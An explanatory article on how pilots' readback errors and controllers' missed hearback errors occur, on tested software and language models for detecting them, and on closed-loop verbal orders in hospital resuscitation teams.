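On 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 was lined up for take-off in fog while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing along the same runway. The controller gave the KLM crew a route clearance, which told them where to fly after leaving the ground but did not allow them to take off. But the clearance included the word "take-off" in an instruction about the turn to make afterwards. The captain had already begun to accelerate when the first officer read back the route and added, "we are now at take-off".

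The controller took the phrase to mean that the aircraft was in position and waiting. He answered "OK", then told the KLM crew to stand by for take-off. That instruction overlapped with a call from the Pan Am crew reporting that they were still on the runway, and the KLM crew heard "OK" followed by a shrill noise. The collision killed 583 people.

Checking the route against the readback would not have revealed the problem, because the misunderstanding lay in the words the first officer added at the end. The controller's "OK" was just as ambiguous, since it could acknowledge the report, confirm the route or give permission to take off. Clearer wording might not have been enough on its own, given the fog, the blocked calls and the captain's decision to start the take-off without clearance. But if the first officer had said "we are taking off", the controller would have had a much better chance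 of ordering the aircraft to stop.

Under international phraseology, controllers now say "take-off" only to clear an aircraft to take off or to cancel that clearance, and pilots use the word only when reading these back. In other exchanges they say "departure" or "airborne", so a crew waiting at the runway reports "ready for departure". The restriction makes a route clearance harder to mistake for permission to take off. It also gives the controller a reason to intervene at once if a crew without a take-off clearance uses the word.

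Other ambiguous phrases remain in use. On the 2006 recordings, Prinzo and colleagues heard pilots answer "down to two five zero" both when told to slow down and when given a new altitude. The digits are right in either case, but the controller can't tell whether the pilot means 250 knots or about 25,000 feet. Adding "knots" or "flight level" would make the meaning clear.

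## Listening to the readback: how often errors occur and go unnoticed

Clear wording reduces readback errors but does not eliminate them, so controllers have to catch those that remain. Researchers have measured how often they do by listening to recordings of ordinary radio traffic. Pilots rarely make readback errors, but controllers miss between a tenth and half of these errors, depending on where they work. The recordings don't explain the misses very well, because they don't show what else the controller was doing. Most of the evidence on causes comes from incident reports and investigations.

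### Readback errors in ten control towers

For the 1994 tower study, a former controller and two pilots analysed 48 hours of tape from ten US towers, half from busy periods and half from moderately busy ones. Cardosi set aside greetings, requests for information and similar calls, which left 8,444 substantive messages, such as take-off clearances and taxi instructions. Pilots made 19 readback errors, and controllers failed to correct seven of them.

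Readback errors therefore followed about one in 440 messages, and controllers missed 37% of the errors. Fewer than one message in a thousand led to an uncorrected error. On average, a readback error occurred at each controller's position every two and a half hours, and an uncorrected one every seven hours.

The 0.2% figure probably underestimates how often pilots misheard. They read back only 65% of the messages, 28% in full and 37% in part. They answered most of the others with "roger" or a similar acknowledgement, or just a click of the microphone button. A pilot who clicked the button may have misheard, but the tape would not show it. Pilots asked for a repeat 78 times, four times as often as they made a readback error, so when the tape shows a pilot having trouble with a message, the pilot usually knew it.

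Nineteen errors are too few for a precise estimate of the share that controllers miss, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 60%. The result can also shift with a single judgement about what counts as an error. One pilot, told to cross runway 29 left, read back 29 right, and the controller did not object. Cardosi did not count this, treating it as a slip of the tongue because the aircraft had just landed on 29 right. Including it would raise the share of missed errors to eight in 20, or 40%.

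More than half of the 19 errors involved taxi instructions or confused the left and right runways of the same number. In one of the other errors, the controller gave a heading of 135 and a take-off clearance for runway 12, and the pilot read back a heading of 120. The controller missed the error and later had to correct the aircraft's course. Three of the seven missed errors followed messages that ended by telling the pilot to contact the ground controller. The tower controllers may already have turned to the next aircraft, but three cases are too few to show this, and Cardosi does not try to explain the misses.

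### Approach control and other positions

Approach controllers guide aircraft through the airspace around an airport. Cardosi cites a 1993 study by Morrow, Lee and Rodvold, who found a readback error rate below 1% on approach frequencies, with controllers correcting only about half of the errors. Cardosi, Brett and Han found similar results in a 1996 study, with 60% of errors corrected.

| Controller's position | Readback errors corrected | Readback errors missed |
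|---|---|---|
| En route | 89% | 11% |
| Tower | 63% | 37% |
| Approach | 60% | 40% |
| Ground (taxiing aircraft) | 50% | 50% |

En route controllers seem to do much better than the others, but their figure comes from only 27 readback errors, of which they missed three, so the gap between them and the tower controllers may be partly chance. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that the controller's workload at the time may matter, but they could not test this from the tapes. They estimate close to one readback error an hour on each frequency across the four positions.

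Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2006), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance*, analysed 50 hours of busy traffic recorded by five US approach facilities in late 2003 and early 2004. Full readbacks had risen to 82%, from 60% in the 1996 study, which gave controllers more to check. Pilots had also become less likely to answer with a call sign that differed from the controller's. Headings and radio frequencies were still the items they most often got wrong.

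Some pilots had also begun to round numbers, turning a call sign ending in 528 into 520 or reading back an altitude of 3,500 feet as "three point five". A controller who hears this has to decide whether the pilot has misunderstood or is just being casual.

Prinzo and colleagues point out that neither approach study accounted for the controller's display, which shows each aircraft's altitude, speed and track. The display can help a controller make sense of a garbled reply, or later reveal an error that nobody corrected in the recorded exchange.

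### What counts as an error, and as a correction

Error rates can differ greatly between studies because researchers count different things. In the tower recordings, Cardosi counted 19 readback errors and, separately, 81 replies in which the pilot used a different call sign from the controller. Combining them would give 100 errors, or 1.2% of messages, and raise the share that nobody corrected from 37% to about half, even though the controllers' work was the same. Nearly all the extra errors were harmless. The call sign the pilot used belonged to another aircraft on the frequency in only one case.

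Cardosi counts 48% of the call sign discrepancies as corrected, but in most of these cases one side switched to the other's version in a later call. A pilot or controller openly questioned or corrected the call sign in only about 11 of the 81 cases. If only those cases count as corrected, 86% of the discrepancies went uncorrected.

Counting omissions as errors can change the result even more. Pilots gave partial readbacks to more than 3,000 of the tower messages, and controllers had little reason to challenge most of them. Counting every omission as an error would give a very high error rate on the same tapes, with almost all of the errors uncorrected. Most of the "faulty" readbacks in the 2006 en route recordings contained no wrong information because omissions were counted as faults. For safety, a count of wrong items is more useful if it also includes omissions that could change what the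 aircraft does, such as a missing "hold short".

### From missed errors to reported incidents

Very few missed errors lead to a reported incident. In *Air-ground Communication Safety Study*, van Es (2004) analysed 444 incidents relevant to Europe from January 2002 to August 2003, all involving communication between controllers and airline or other commercial pilots. He estimates that pilots received 183 million instructions in that time, which gives 2.4 reported incidents per million. Readback errors that the controller missed were the largest group, at 31%, or roughly 0.75 per million instructions.

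In the towers Cardosi studied, about 830 readback errors per million messages went uncorrected. The comparison is very rough, because the two studies cover different decades, regions and phases of flight, and many incidents go unreported. Even so, it suggests that hundreds of errors are missed for every one that leads to a report. Often no other aircraft is in the way, or someone notices the mistake before it matters.

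The often-quoted figure that communication plays a part in 70 to 80% of aviation incidents is a poor guide to how often readback fails. People usually credit it to NASA's early work on incident reports. Van Es's 444 incidents were only 1% of all reported occurrences and 23% of the occurrences related to air traffic control. The share can be much higher if "communication" is defined more broadly. Grayson and Billings's 1981 study for NASA, as Cardosi and colleagues summarise it, included equipment failures and messages that nobody sent, and readback could not have caught many of these problems. We also can't use a share of incident reports to estimate how often an ordinary exchange goes wrong.

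### Why controllers miss errors

In 1986 Monan examined 417 communication errors for NASA and drew attention to hearback errors, but his report contains little data on their causes. Cardosi and colleagues looked for causes in 386 reports that pilots and controllers sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) between 1991 and 1996. Of the 407 errors in these reports, 47% were readback errors that the controller did not correct. In another 25%, the pilot gave no readback. A further 18% were mostly cases in which the pilot correctly read back a mistaken instruction and the controller did not notice the mistake.

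These reports are a biased sample, because people seldom report an error that someone corrected at once. On the tapes, pilots were less likely to get an altitude wrong than any other item. But altitudes account for 47% of the uncorrected readback errors in the reports, presumably because a wrong altitude is more likely to cause trouble. The reports are more useful for showing how an error can go unnoticed than how often each cause is responsible.

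Missing readbacks were much rarer in van Es's incidents, at 3%. His sample contains many radio failures, which the American study excluded. But even among the three kinds of error that Cardosi and colleagues describe, missing readbacks make up 8% of his cases and 28% of theirs. This gap fits the narrower readback rules in the United States, although differences in reporting could also explain it.

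#### Expectation

Controllers expect to hear what they have just said, and nearly every readback matches it. In the tower study, about one readback in 290 contained an error. Cardosi and colleagues consider this expectation the most basic reason for hearback errors, perhaps too obvious for people to mention in their reports.

In one report, a controller with more than 17 aircraft on the frequency gave two of them a heading of 270. The first pilot answered, "Roger 270." The second said, "OK, leaving 310 for 270," without specifying whether the numbers were headings or flight levels. The controller had just heard 270 used as a heading and assumed that the second pilot was turning from heading 310 to 270. The pilot was actually descending from flight level 310 to 270, and the aircraft lost its required separation.

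Catching one mistake doesn't guarantee that the controller will catch the next. During a training session in heavy traffic, a pilot cleared to 10,000 feet, with a turn after passing 3,000, read back "13" and "2". The controllers corrected the altitude for the turn but missed the "13". In one of van Es's cases, a pilot cleared to flight level 150 read back 180. The controller challenged this, but then accidentally cleared the aircraft to 130 and didn't notice the mistake when the pilot correctly read back 130.

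#### Competing tasks

A controller listening to a readback may already be planning the next call or working out how to keep two other aircraft apart. One controller told ASRS about missing a readback while briefing a replacement and being told by a supervisor about a change of configuration. Another complained of losing their certification after missing perhaps one readback in a hundred, while nothing happened to the pilot who had made the mistake. In Captain Merrell's case, pilots had the opposite complaint about the FAA.

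Heavy traffic may also cause more readback errors if it makes controllers speak faster. In a laboratory study by Bürki-Cohen, pilots made an error or asked for a repeat after 5% of complex instructions spoken at 156 words a minute, and after 12% when the same controller spoke at 210 words a minute.

Cardosi and colleagues doubt that telling careful controllers to pay attention helps. They recommend that controllers compare each readback with the notes on the flight strip, which records the aircraft's clearance. This gives controllers something to check against besides memory, but it takes a moment of attention that a busy controller may not have.

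#### Similar call signs

Sometimes the readback is correct but comes from the wrong aircraft. In the tower recordings, two flights of the same airline, numbered 218 and 1018, were approaching the same runway. The controller cleared the nearer one to land, and the other accepted the clearance. The nearer aircraft landed without incident, although its crew had either not replied or had their reply blocked.

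Similar call signs were a factor in 15% of the American reports and 20% of van Es's incidents, and in roughly four out of ten of the uncorrected readback errors in his data. In the American reports, the controller had warned the pilots about the similarity in only one of 56 cases. Cardosi and colleagues take this as a sign that warnings help. They may be right, but we would also need to know how often controllers give such warnings when nothing goes wrong.

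#### Blocked and unclear transmissions

When the wrong pilot answers, the two replies may overlap, as they did in Captain Merrell's case, and the controller may hear only one of them. Van Es describes a more dangerous example. A crew had just landed on runway 16R in low visibility, and the controller told them to hold short of 16L. The first officer replied from habit that they were cleared to cross it. A call from a towing crew came over the tower loudspeaker at the same moment, and both the controller and the supervisor missed the error. An aircraft taking off on 16L cleared the tail of the crew's aircraft by less than 100 feet.

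The captain had missed the original instruction, but he accepted the readback because it sounded right and the controller did not object. A readback error that the controller misses can therefore mislead others in the cockpit as well as the pilot who made it.

Even a short break in the signal can hide a readback error. In an Australian incident that van Es quotes, a controller in Darwin told colleagues in Brisbane that an aircraft would fly at level 350. They understood 390 and read back "three niner zero", but the signal broke up during "niner" and the Darwin controller took it for "five". Another aircraft was flying the opposite way at 350, and one of the crews noticed the conflict and took avoiding action.

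### Two runway incursions in Japan

On 12 October 2011, a Hawaiian Airlines Boeing 767, registered N588HA, was waiting beside a runway at Kansai airport with 208 people on board. Its crew had already correctly read back an instruction to hold short. As an arriving aircraft passed in front of them, the controller said "hold position" and told them to expect departure after the next arrival. The first officer answered, "Position and hold."

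According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), American controllers used "position and hold" until September 2010 to tell a crew to enter the runway and wait there. All three pilots thought they had heard that phrase. The controller, who was not especially busy, noticed that the readback had reversed "hold" and "position", but he had never heard the American phrase and assumed that the crew had understood him.

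The crew heard no objection and taxied onto the runway. The controller then cleared a cargo aircraft to land there, saw the Hawaiian aircraft, and told the cargo crew to go around (abandon the landing) when they were about three nautical miles from the runway.

The controller had heard the difference but didn't know that it mattered, so more attentive listening might not have been enough. "Hold short of runway zero six right" would have been a better instruction because it states where to wait. The first officer's readback also left out the second half of the message, about departing after the next arrival. The Board thinks the crew probably took that part as information about an aircraft that would land after they had left. Asking the first officer to read it back might have exposed the misunderstanding.

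In May 2012 Japan tightened its rules to require controllers to ask for a complete readback if a crew's reply to an instruction to hold short was ambiguous or did not include "holding" or "holding short". On 5 July that year, a similar incident happened at Naha airport.

A China Eastern Airbus A319, registered B2332, was taxiing out when the controller told the crew to hold short of runway 18 and report when ready. The three pilots thought they had been told to "line up and wait", which would have allowed them onto the runway. The pilot in the rear seat read this back, but his first words are barely intelligible on the recording, and the rest, "Runway One Eight, report ready", fitted either instruction.

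The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2015) explains why the controller may have missed the error. She was holding her headset and listening through a loudspeaker. A nearby loudspeaker was carrying another crew's readback of a different instruction on the ground frequency, and the two replies overlapped for about 1.2 seconds. She thought the reply sounded like "Hold short of Runway 18, report when ready". The new rule could not help her because she believed she had heard the required words.

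The controller stressed "hold short" because the crew was from a foreign airline, but this may have made the instruction harder to hear. She was holding the headset in her hand, so her breath probably struck the microphone opening directly and distorted those words. The Board considers it only "somewhat likely" that the noise contributed, because the aircraft's voice recorder had already recorded over the exchange.

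The captain and first officer both cited the lack of a correction as a reason for continuing. In the crew's routine, the pilot working the radio would read back an instruction and, if the controller did not correct him, repeat it to the pilots in front. All three had been listening, and the first officer thought one of the others would have noticed a mistake. But they had all misunderstood in the same way, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

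The controller discovered the mistake when the crew reported that they were ready for departure and she looked towards them. She told an approaching Airbus A320 to go around when it was about two nautical miles from the runway. The Board classified both incidents as having ample time or distance to avoid a collision. Naha's controllers now have instructions to mention relevant traffic, where possible, when they tell an aircraft to hold short. A crew that mishears the instruction but hears about an aircraft on final approach has reason to doubt that they are allowed to enter the runway.

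### The incomplete readback at Goa

On 3 April 2026 an Air India Express Boeing 737 with 171 passengers entered a runway at Goa's Dabolim airport as an Indian Navy fighter was taking off. According to Gajara's *Goa Airport Near-Miss*, the ground controller had changed the departure runway and told the crew to "expect backtrack". This meant they would probably have to taxi along the runway to reach their take-off point, but they did not yet have permission to enter it.

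The controller then told the airliner's crew to taxi via N2 and hold at the holding point for runway 08. The co-pilot, who was still in training, read back only "Taxi via N2 Runway 08", and the controller did not ask for the missing instruction to hold. The captain believed they already had clearance to enter the runway and told the co-pilot to report that they were entering it. The fighter pilot lifted off early and passed over the airliner.

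India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau has since published its final report. According to Business Today's *Air India Express crew lapses led to Goa runway incursion* (2026), the bureau found that the pilot flying had taken "expect backtrack" as clearance to enter the runway and taxi along it. Senjo (*Goa runway incursion*, 2026) reports that the bureau gives two probable causes: this misinterpretation and the crew's failure to follow instructions.

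Every word of the co-pilot's readback was correct, but it left out the instruction to hold. The controller could catch the error only by noticing the omission. If the controller had asked for the missing instruction, the co-pilot would have had to say "hold at holding point" in front of the captain, who thought they could go ahead. The crew might then have questioned what "expect backtrack" meant before reaching the runway.

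## Software that checks readbacks

At Goa, a program that compared the controller's instruction with the readback could have flagged the missing instruction to hold. Expectation and competing tasks lead controllers to miss errors but do not affect software. However, the software has to interpret fast, noisy and abbreviated speech, and controllers will start ignoring its alerts if most are wrong. Researchers have tested several prototypes since 2017, and false alarms have been a bigger problem than missed errors.

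### From two radio messages to an alert

Speech recognition first turns each transmission into text. The software then extracts the call sign, the type of command, its value and any condition attached to it. It pairs each instruction with its reply, compares the two, and alerts the controller if they differ or if no reply comes.

*Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding*, by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, gives an example with a British Airways flight, whose call sign begins with "speed bird". The controller tells the crew to slow to 180 knots until their distance-measuring equipment (DME) shows four miles, and to contact the tower.

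| Information | Controller's words | Pilot's words | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call sign | "speed bird two zero zero zero" | "speed bird two thousand" | Same flight |
| Speed | "reduce one eight zero knots" | "one eighty" | Same value, unit missing |
| Condition | "until DME four miles" | "to DME four" | Same condition, unit missing |
| Next controller | "contact tower" | "tower" | Same |
| Frequency | "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" | "one eighteen seven" | Same value |

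The readback is correct, but it has half as many words as the instruction and puts the call sign last instead of first. "Eighty", "eighteen" and "thousand" appear only in the pilot's version. A program that matched words would probably report an error. A real error, such as "one sixty" instead of "one eighty", would have changed only one more word. Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues (2021), in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety*, call word-level comparison "hopeless".

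Even after extraction, the software needs rules about which differences to ignore. In recordings from three air traffic service providers, Helmke and colleagues found that pilots left out a unit such as "flight level" in 26% to 42% of their messages. The software must therefore accept "one eighty" as a readback of "one eight zero knots", but reject a left turn read back for a right turn.

Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for such rules in 150 exchanges between ground controllers and pilots at New York's Kennedy airport. Controllers let pilots repeat the parts of an instruction in a different order, leave out the direction of a turn, or answer a frequency change with only a goodbye. They insisted on a correction in only three exchanges. In one, a controller told a pilot to cross runway 31 left. The pilot read back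 13 left, repeated the mistake after the first correction, and got it right after the second.

Since controllers catch many errors themselves, the software also needs to avoid telling them what they already know. Helmke and colleagues describe a design in which a yellow light appears at once and turns red only if the controller has not corrected the error within a few seconds. Retired controllers who advised Chen and colleagues also liked having a delay. They rejected a feature that suggested what to say next, because they thought it left the controller too little discretion.

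The software checks the readback only against what the controller said, so it will miss cases where the controller misspeaks or where the pilot repeats the instruction correctly but misunderstands it.

### Prototypes in New York and Iceland

A 2017 study by Chen and colleagues at MITRE, a research organisation that advises the FAA, was an early test of whether software could check readbacks. Their speech recogniser had a word error rate of 15% for controllers and 32% for pilots, who tend to speak abruptly and often leave out the command. They simulated the software's alerts for 220 instructions to hold short of a runway, 199 of which pilots had read back completely. The software would have flagged 19 of the 21 incomplete or missing readbacks, but also 18 of the complete ones, so nearly half of its alerts would have been false.

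Speech recognition was much better by the time of HAAWAII, a European project led by the German Aerospace Center. Helmke and colleagues report word error rates of about 3% for Icelandic en route controllers and 10% for pilots. They tested their software on 7.7 hours of speech from 2020, containing 2,200 exchanges and 87 readback problems. A program with hand-written rules looked for mismatches and missing replies. In a combined version, a neural network then confirmed or rejected the program's alarms about wrong readbacks.

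| What the software worked from | Problems detected, out of 87 | False alarms | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings that people had checked | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Human transcripts | 82 | 113 | 58% |
| Speech recognition, rules alone | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| Speech recognition, rules and neural network | 71 | 145 | 67% |

Extracting the meaning increased false alarms the most, even when the software had a perfect transcript. One controller told a crew to continue climbing to flight level 390 and to cross a point called RAPAX at 08:38 or later. The software missed the time restriction in the instruction, and in the readback it treated RAPAX as a condition on the climb.

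The combined version flagged about 7% of the exchanges that contained no error. It raised an alarm for roughly every two minutes of recorded speech, and two out of three alarms were false.

The 82% detection rate also needs careful interpretation. About half of the 87 problems were missing readbacks, and detecting those is a different task from spotting a wrong number. The researchers screened the exchanges automatically for possible problems and then checked those by hand, so any error the screening missed would not count against the software.

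In May 2022 six Icelandic controllers acted out 76 exchanges, 51 of them with deliberate errors. The software again detected 82% of the errors, and this time only 13% of its alarms were false. But it flagged six of the 25 correct readbacks (24%), a much higher share than in the real recordings. Its alarms looked more reliable because two-thirds of the exchanges contained an error.

### Language models as checkers

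Hand-written rules are hard to extend to every way a pilot might phrase a reply. Large language models are trained on far more varied language, and researchers hope they can recognise equivalent readbacks without a separate rule for each one.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested software for checking readbacks on 1,140 pairs of messages from Chinese radio traffic. The software had to sort each pair into one of five classes: correct, incorrect, incomplete, non-standard, or not a readback at all. Two programs that compared characters or short strings of them got about 26% right. A language model with a detailed hand-written prompt got 42.63%. A program that called every pair correct would have done better than all of these, because 48% of the pairs were correct readbacks. With a simpler prompt and no examples, the model scored exactly 48%, probably because it called every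 pair correct.

SCOPE, which Deng and colleagues built around the same model, reached 91.05%. A small classifier, trained on 2,456 labelled pairs, first predicts the class of a new pair. The software then looks up similar instructions and gives the language model four examples of each class, with their meanings marked. The model works out the meaning of both new messages, then accepts or changes the classifier's prediction.

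Much of the improvement came from the classifier, which scored 87.02% on its own. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, where it raised accuracy from 72% to 91%. In one case, the controller assigned heading 330 and the pilot read back "30". The classifier marked the readback correct, probably because the two messages were otherwise similar, but the language model detected the error.

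The test was easier than a control room because the system worked from transcripts made by trained controllers, and the researchers had created the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. The Icelandic results show how much harder real errors can be to detect. Helmke and colleagues' neural network detected 98% of artificial errors but only 43% of the problems in the real recordings, partly because many of those were missing readbacks, which it had not learned to find.

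An alert also has to arrive before the aircraft responds to the instruction. With a smaller language model, SCOPE took about three seconds per readback on a single graphics card, and its accuracy fell to 88%. That leaves little time, especially since the three seconds do not include speech recognition.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

An accuracy score gives a wrong altitude and a wrong radio frequency the same weight. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to lose or misread each kind of information. Altitudes and runways averaged 8.8, headings 7.2, conditions 5.1, frequencies 3.9 and speeds 2.6.

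They turned these ratings into weights for testing how well a model extracts the information in an instruction. They used a geometric mean, which falls steeply when an important item is wrong, because an ordinary weighted average would let a model make up for a wrong altitude by getting several minor items right. If the wrong or missing items carry a share *f* of the total weight, the score is about $10^{-5f}$.

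In one example from Chang and colleagues, a model mistakes "singapore ground" for "singapore tower". The error carries 8% of the weight, so the ordinary average is 0.92 and the stricter score is 0.39. In another, the model mistakes flight level 240 for 250. This error carries 32% of the weight, so the average is 0.68 and the stricter score is 0.02. Chang and colleagues chose the 5 in the exponent, which sets how harsh the stricter score is, but when they varied it, the main rankings of the models stayed the same. The stricter score also agreed better than a standard measure with controllers' judgements of 200 model outputs, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.44.

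The readback test used 1,000 controlled examples, 100 of each of ten types. Three types were correct, including readbacks with filler words or unusual number formats, and seven were wrong. Without examples in the prompt, six models judged 71 to 79% of the readbacks correctly. Since 700 of the readbacks were wrong, always answering "wrong" would have scored 70%. Three small models reached 93 to 95% after fine-tuning (further training) on 2,853 examples. Those examples contained the same kinds of artificial error as the test, so the models might do less well on real errors.

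Models with similar accuracy could differ greatly in how they rated risk. When given no examples, gpt-4o-mini and qwen-plus correctly judged whether a readback was correct in 79% and 78% of cases, but gpt-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 46% of cases and qwen-plus in only 5%. If software used these ratings to decide which alerts to show, a controller would miss many more of the serious errors with gpt-4o-mini.

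Dropped conditions, such as a missing "after passing RIVER", were among the hardest errors to identify. When given no examples, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.38 on them and 0.76 on wrong call signs, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications. As in the readback at Goa, every word the pilot says may be correct, but the pilot has left out part of the instruction.

Neither study shows what the best models can do. Chang and colleagues gave the readback test only to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-4o-mini, qwen-plus and small Qwen3 and Llama models, and Deng and colleagues got their main result with Qwen3-14B. Considerably stronger models were available by late 2026. They would probably make fewer mistakes about meaning, but they would still need accurate speech recognition and have to respond quickly.

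### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose pilots make errors in 100 of 10,000 readbacks, a rate within the range researchers have found in radio recordings. The software detects 91% of the errors, as SCOPE did with altered readbacks, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct readbacks. The 5% is an assumption, slightly lower than the 7% in the Icelandic recordings and the 9% in the New York test.

The software would then produce 91 true alerts. It would also flag 5% of the 9,900 correct readbacks, or 495 false alerts, so only about one alert in six would be right. In a test where half of the readbacks were wrong, 95% of the same software's alerts would be right. A good result on such a balanced test is therefore a poor guide to how often the alerts would be right for a controller.

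| Correct readbacks wrongly flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 91 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 91 | 10 | 90% |

Delaying the alert until the controller has had a chance to react reduces the number of alerts but makes this proportion worse. If controllers correct 60 of the 100 errors themselves, the software can usefully point out about 36 of the remaining 40. The delay doesn't remove any false alerts, because a controller who has heard a correct readback has no reason to correct it. The controller would therefore see 36 true alerts and 495 false ones, or about one true alert in 15.

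Helmke and colleagues suggested in 2021 that controllers could accept software that detected half of all errors, provided that no more than 10% of its alarms were false. With 91 true alerts, that allows about 10 false ones in 9,900 correct readbacks, or 0.1% of them. This is a fiftieth of the assumed rate and far below anything the prototypes achieved on real speech. The target was the researchers' untested judgement of what controllers would tolerate. In their later paper, they leave open whether a system in which 67% of alarms are false would be unusable, and call for simulations with controllers to find out.

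Alerting for fewer kinds of error may be the most promising way to reduce false alarms. A pilot who reads back the wrong frequency will usually find the right one or call the controller again, while a wrong flight level may need immediate action. Controllers' severity ratings could help decide which errors should trigger an alert. Software that checked only altitudes, runways and instructions to hold short would have fewer items to get wrong, but it would still have to recognise them much more reliably than the prototypes did.

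Even correct alerts would seldom prevent an accident. Chen and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that one in 163,000 uncorrected readback errors at US towers leads to a runway incursion. An occasional alert that prevents a collision could justify the system, but only if controllers haven't learned to ignore its alerts by then.

There is no clear evidence that any air traffic service was using automatic readback checking in daily operations in late 2026. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results, describes plans to follow HAAWAII with trials involving British controllers and a demonstration in Iceland. Deng and colleagues list tests in live control rooms as future work, and Chang and colleagues warn that none of the models they tested should be used in real air traffic control without further validation.

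## Closed-loop communication in resuscitation teams

Hospitals borrowed closed-loop communication from aviation, but resuscitation teams work in very different conditions from people talking over a radio frequency. Ten or more people may be working around one patient. They can see each other, several may be talking at once, and an order may go to the whole room instead of to one person. Researchers who have observed resuscitation teams report that the teams close between 14% and 74% of their loops, depending largely on what counts as closed. There is some evidence that teams carry out confirmed orders sooner and that people remember better what they have repeated, but much less evidence that patients do better.

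### One drug order from start to finish

Suppose a motorcyclist arrives in severe pain, and the doctor leading the team decides to give fentanyl, a strong painkiller. She looks at a nurse and says, "Sara, give fifty micrograms of fentanyl, IV." This call-out names a recipient, a drug, a dose with its unit, and a route (IV means into a vein). Sara's check-back is "Fifty micrograms of fentanyl, IV," and the leader says "Correct." If Sara had said "fifteen", the leader could have corrected her before she drew up the drug. After the injection Sara announces, "Fifty micrograms of fentanyl given," and the nurse keeping the record writes down the dose and the time.

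Addressing a team member by name makes one person responsible for the order. The call-out must also include the drug, dose and route, because the leader can't check a detail that nobody has mentioned.

Some training schemes also expect a final report, which is not one of the three steps. The scoring tool in *Assessment of the Quality of Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* requires teams to confirm orders on receipt and announce when they have carried them out. Without the announcement, the leader may wait for the effect of a drug that nobody has given, or reorder one that has already been given and double the dose.

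This matters more because the spoken order may be the only one. Ryan, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products*, studied an American trauma centre where doctors enter orders in the electronic record only once they can step away from the patient. Until then, a nurse who misheard the dose has no written order to check it against.

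### Where the order breaks down

#### Missing information

A medical student working with Ryan and colleagues stood within five feet of the team leader and noted 186 spoken orders for drugs and blood. Only 14% of the drug orders included the drug's name, dose and route. Leaders most often left out the route, perhaps because everyone assumed the drug would go into a vein. If the researchers had not required the route, 58% of the orders would have been complete. It is harder to excuse leaving out the dose, as leaders did in 38% of orders, or the drug's name, which was missing from 26%, as in "Give another 50 mcg". When the student also began to note units, only four of 100 orders included one.

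None of the 21 orders for blood specified both the product and the blood type, and 11, such as "Hang a unit of blood," specified neither. The hospital kept both O-negative and O-positive blood. Ryan and colleagues began their study after an incomplete order led staff to give O-positive blood to a young woman whose type was O-negative, a mistake that can harm a later pregnancy.

A nurse who answered "Hanging a unit of blood" would repeat the order correctly without settling which blood to fetch, so the important part would be missing, as it was in the co-pilot's words at Goa. "One unit of O negative?" would be a much better answer, because it names the type of blood and lets the leader correct it.

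#### No named recipient

In *Closed-Loop Communication Improves Task Completion in Pediatric Trauma Resuscitation*, El-Shafy, Delgado and colleagues (2017) reviewed videos of 89 injured children arriving at a US trauma centre. Team leaders gave 387 spoken orders. Reviewers could hear 96% of them, but the leaders directed only 126 (33%) to a particular person.

According to Ryan and colleagues, El-Shafy and colleagues counted a loop as closed only if the order was directed to someone, so the 261 orders with no recipient counted as open whatever anyone replied. These made up most of the 286 open loops. When the leader did direct an order to someone, the resuscitation team closed the loop 80% of the time. The most common problem was therefore that the leader did not direct the order to anyone.

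In *Closed loop communication in the trauma bay*, Bhangu, Notario and colleagues (2022) reviewed video of 55 real trauma cases in Toronto and also found that loops often stayed open when the speaker addressed nobody in particular. Each person who hears such an order can reasonably assume that someone else is handling it, or two people may start the same task.

#### A bare "OK"

Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, transcribed everything that staff said in four real and four simulated trauma cases at a Swedish hospital. In the real cases, confirmations were the most common type of remark, making up 17% of the total. Most confirmations were just "yes" or "OK", and only about 9% were part of a closed loop. Like a pilot's "roger", "OK" doesn't show whether the listener understood the message correctly.

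#### No reply from the leader

A leader who has already turned to the next problem may not hear the check-back and so fail to correct "fifteen", which is a hearback error. The nurse ought to take the missing "Correct" as a sign that nobody has checked the dose, but can do so only if the leader normally says it.

#### Repeating the order too late

Ryan and colleagues noticed that nurses often repeated an order after carrying it out, and began to record the timing. In 34 of 60 cases, the repetition came after the patient had received the drug or blood. It still confirmed that the order had been carried out, but it came too late for the leader to prevent a wrong dose. Nurses could have spoken both before and after giving the drug, but the student never saw anyone do this.

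The failures are common in training too. In *Interprofessional Paediatric High-Fidelity Simulation Training*, medical students leading simulated emergencies did not always make clear who should act, nursing students did not always confirm, and some drug orders shouted into the room were incomplete. In one exchange that went better, the student leading the team asked how often they could give adrenaline. One nursing student suggested every three to five minutes and asked what the others thought, and another pointed out that it was still too soon for the next dose. Repeating the leader's words would not have helped, because the leader did not know the right interval.

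### A room instead of a radio channel

People in a resuscitation room often talk over each other, and an order can be lost without the buzz that overlapping radio calls usually produce. Bhangu and colleagues counted a median of two parallel conversations in the less severe cases and one in the more severe. In a typical case, the nurse keeping the record had to ask someone to repeat themselves once or twice. At the hospital that Ryan and colleagues studied, curtains separate four resuscitation spaces in one large area. Even five feet from the leader, a student could not make out 22% of the drug orders.

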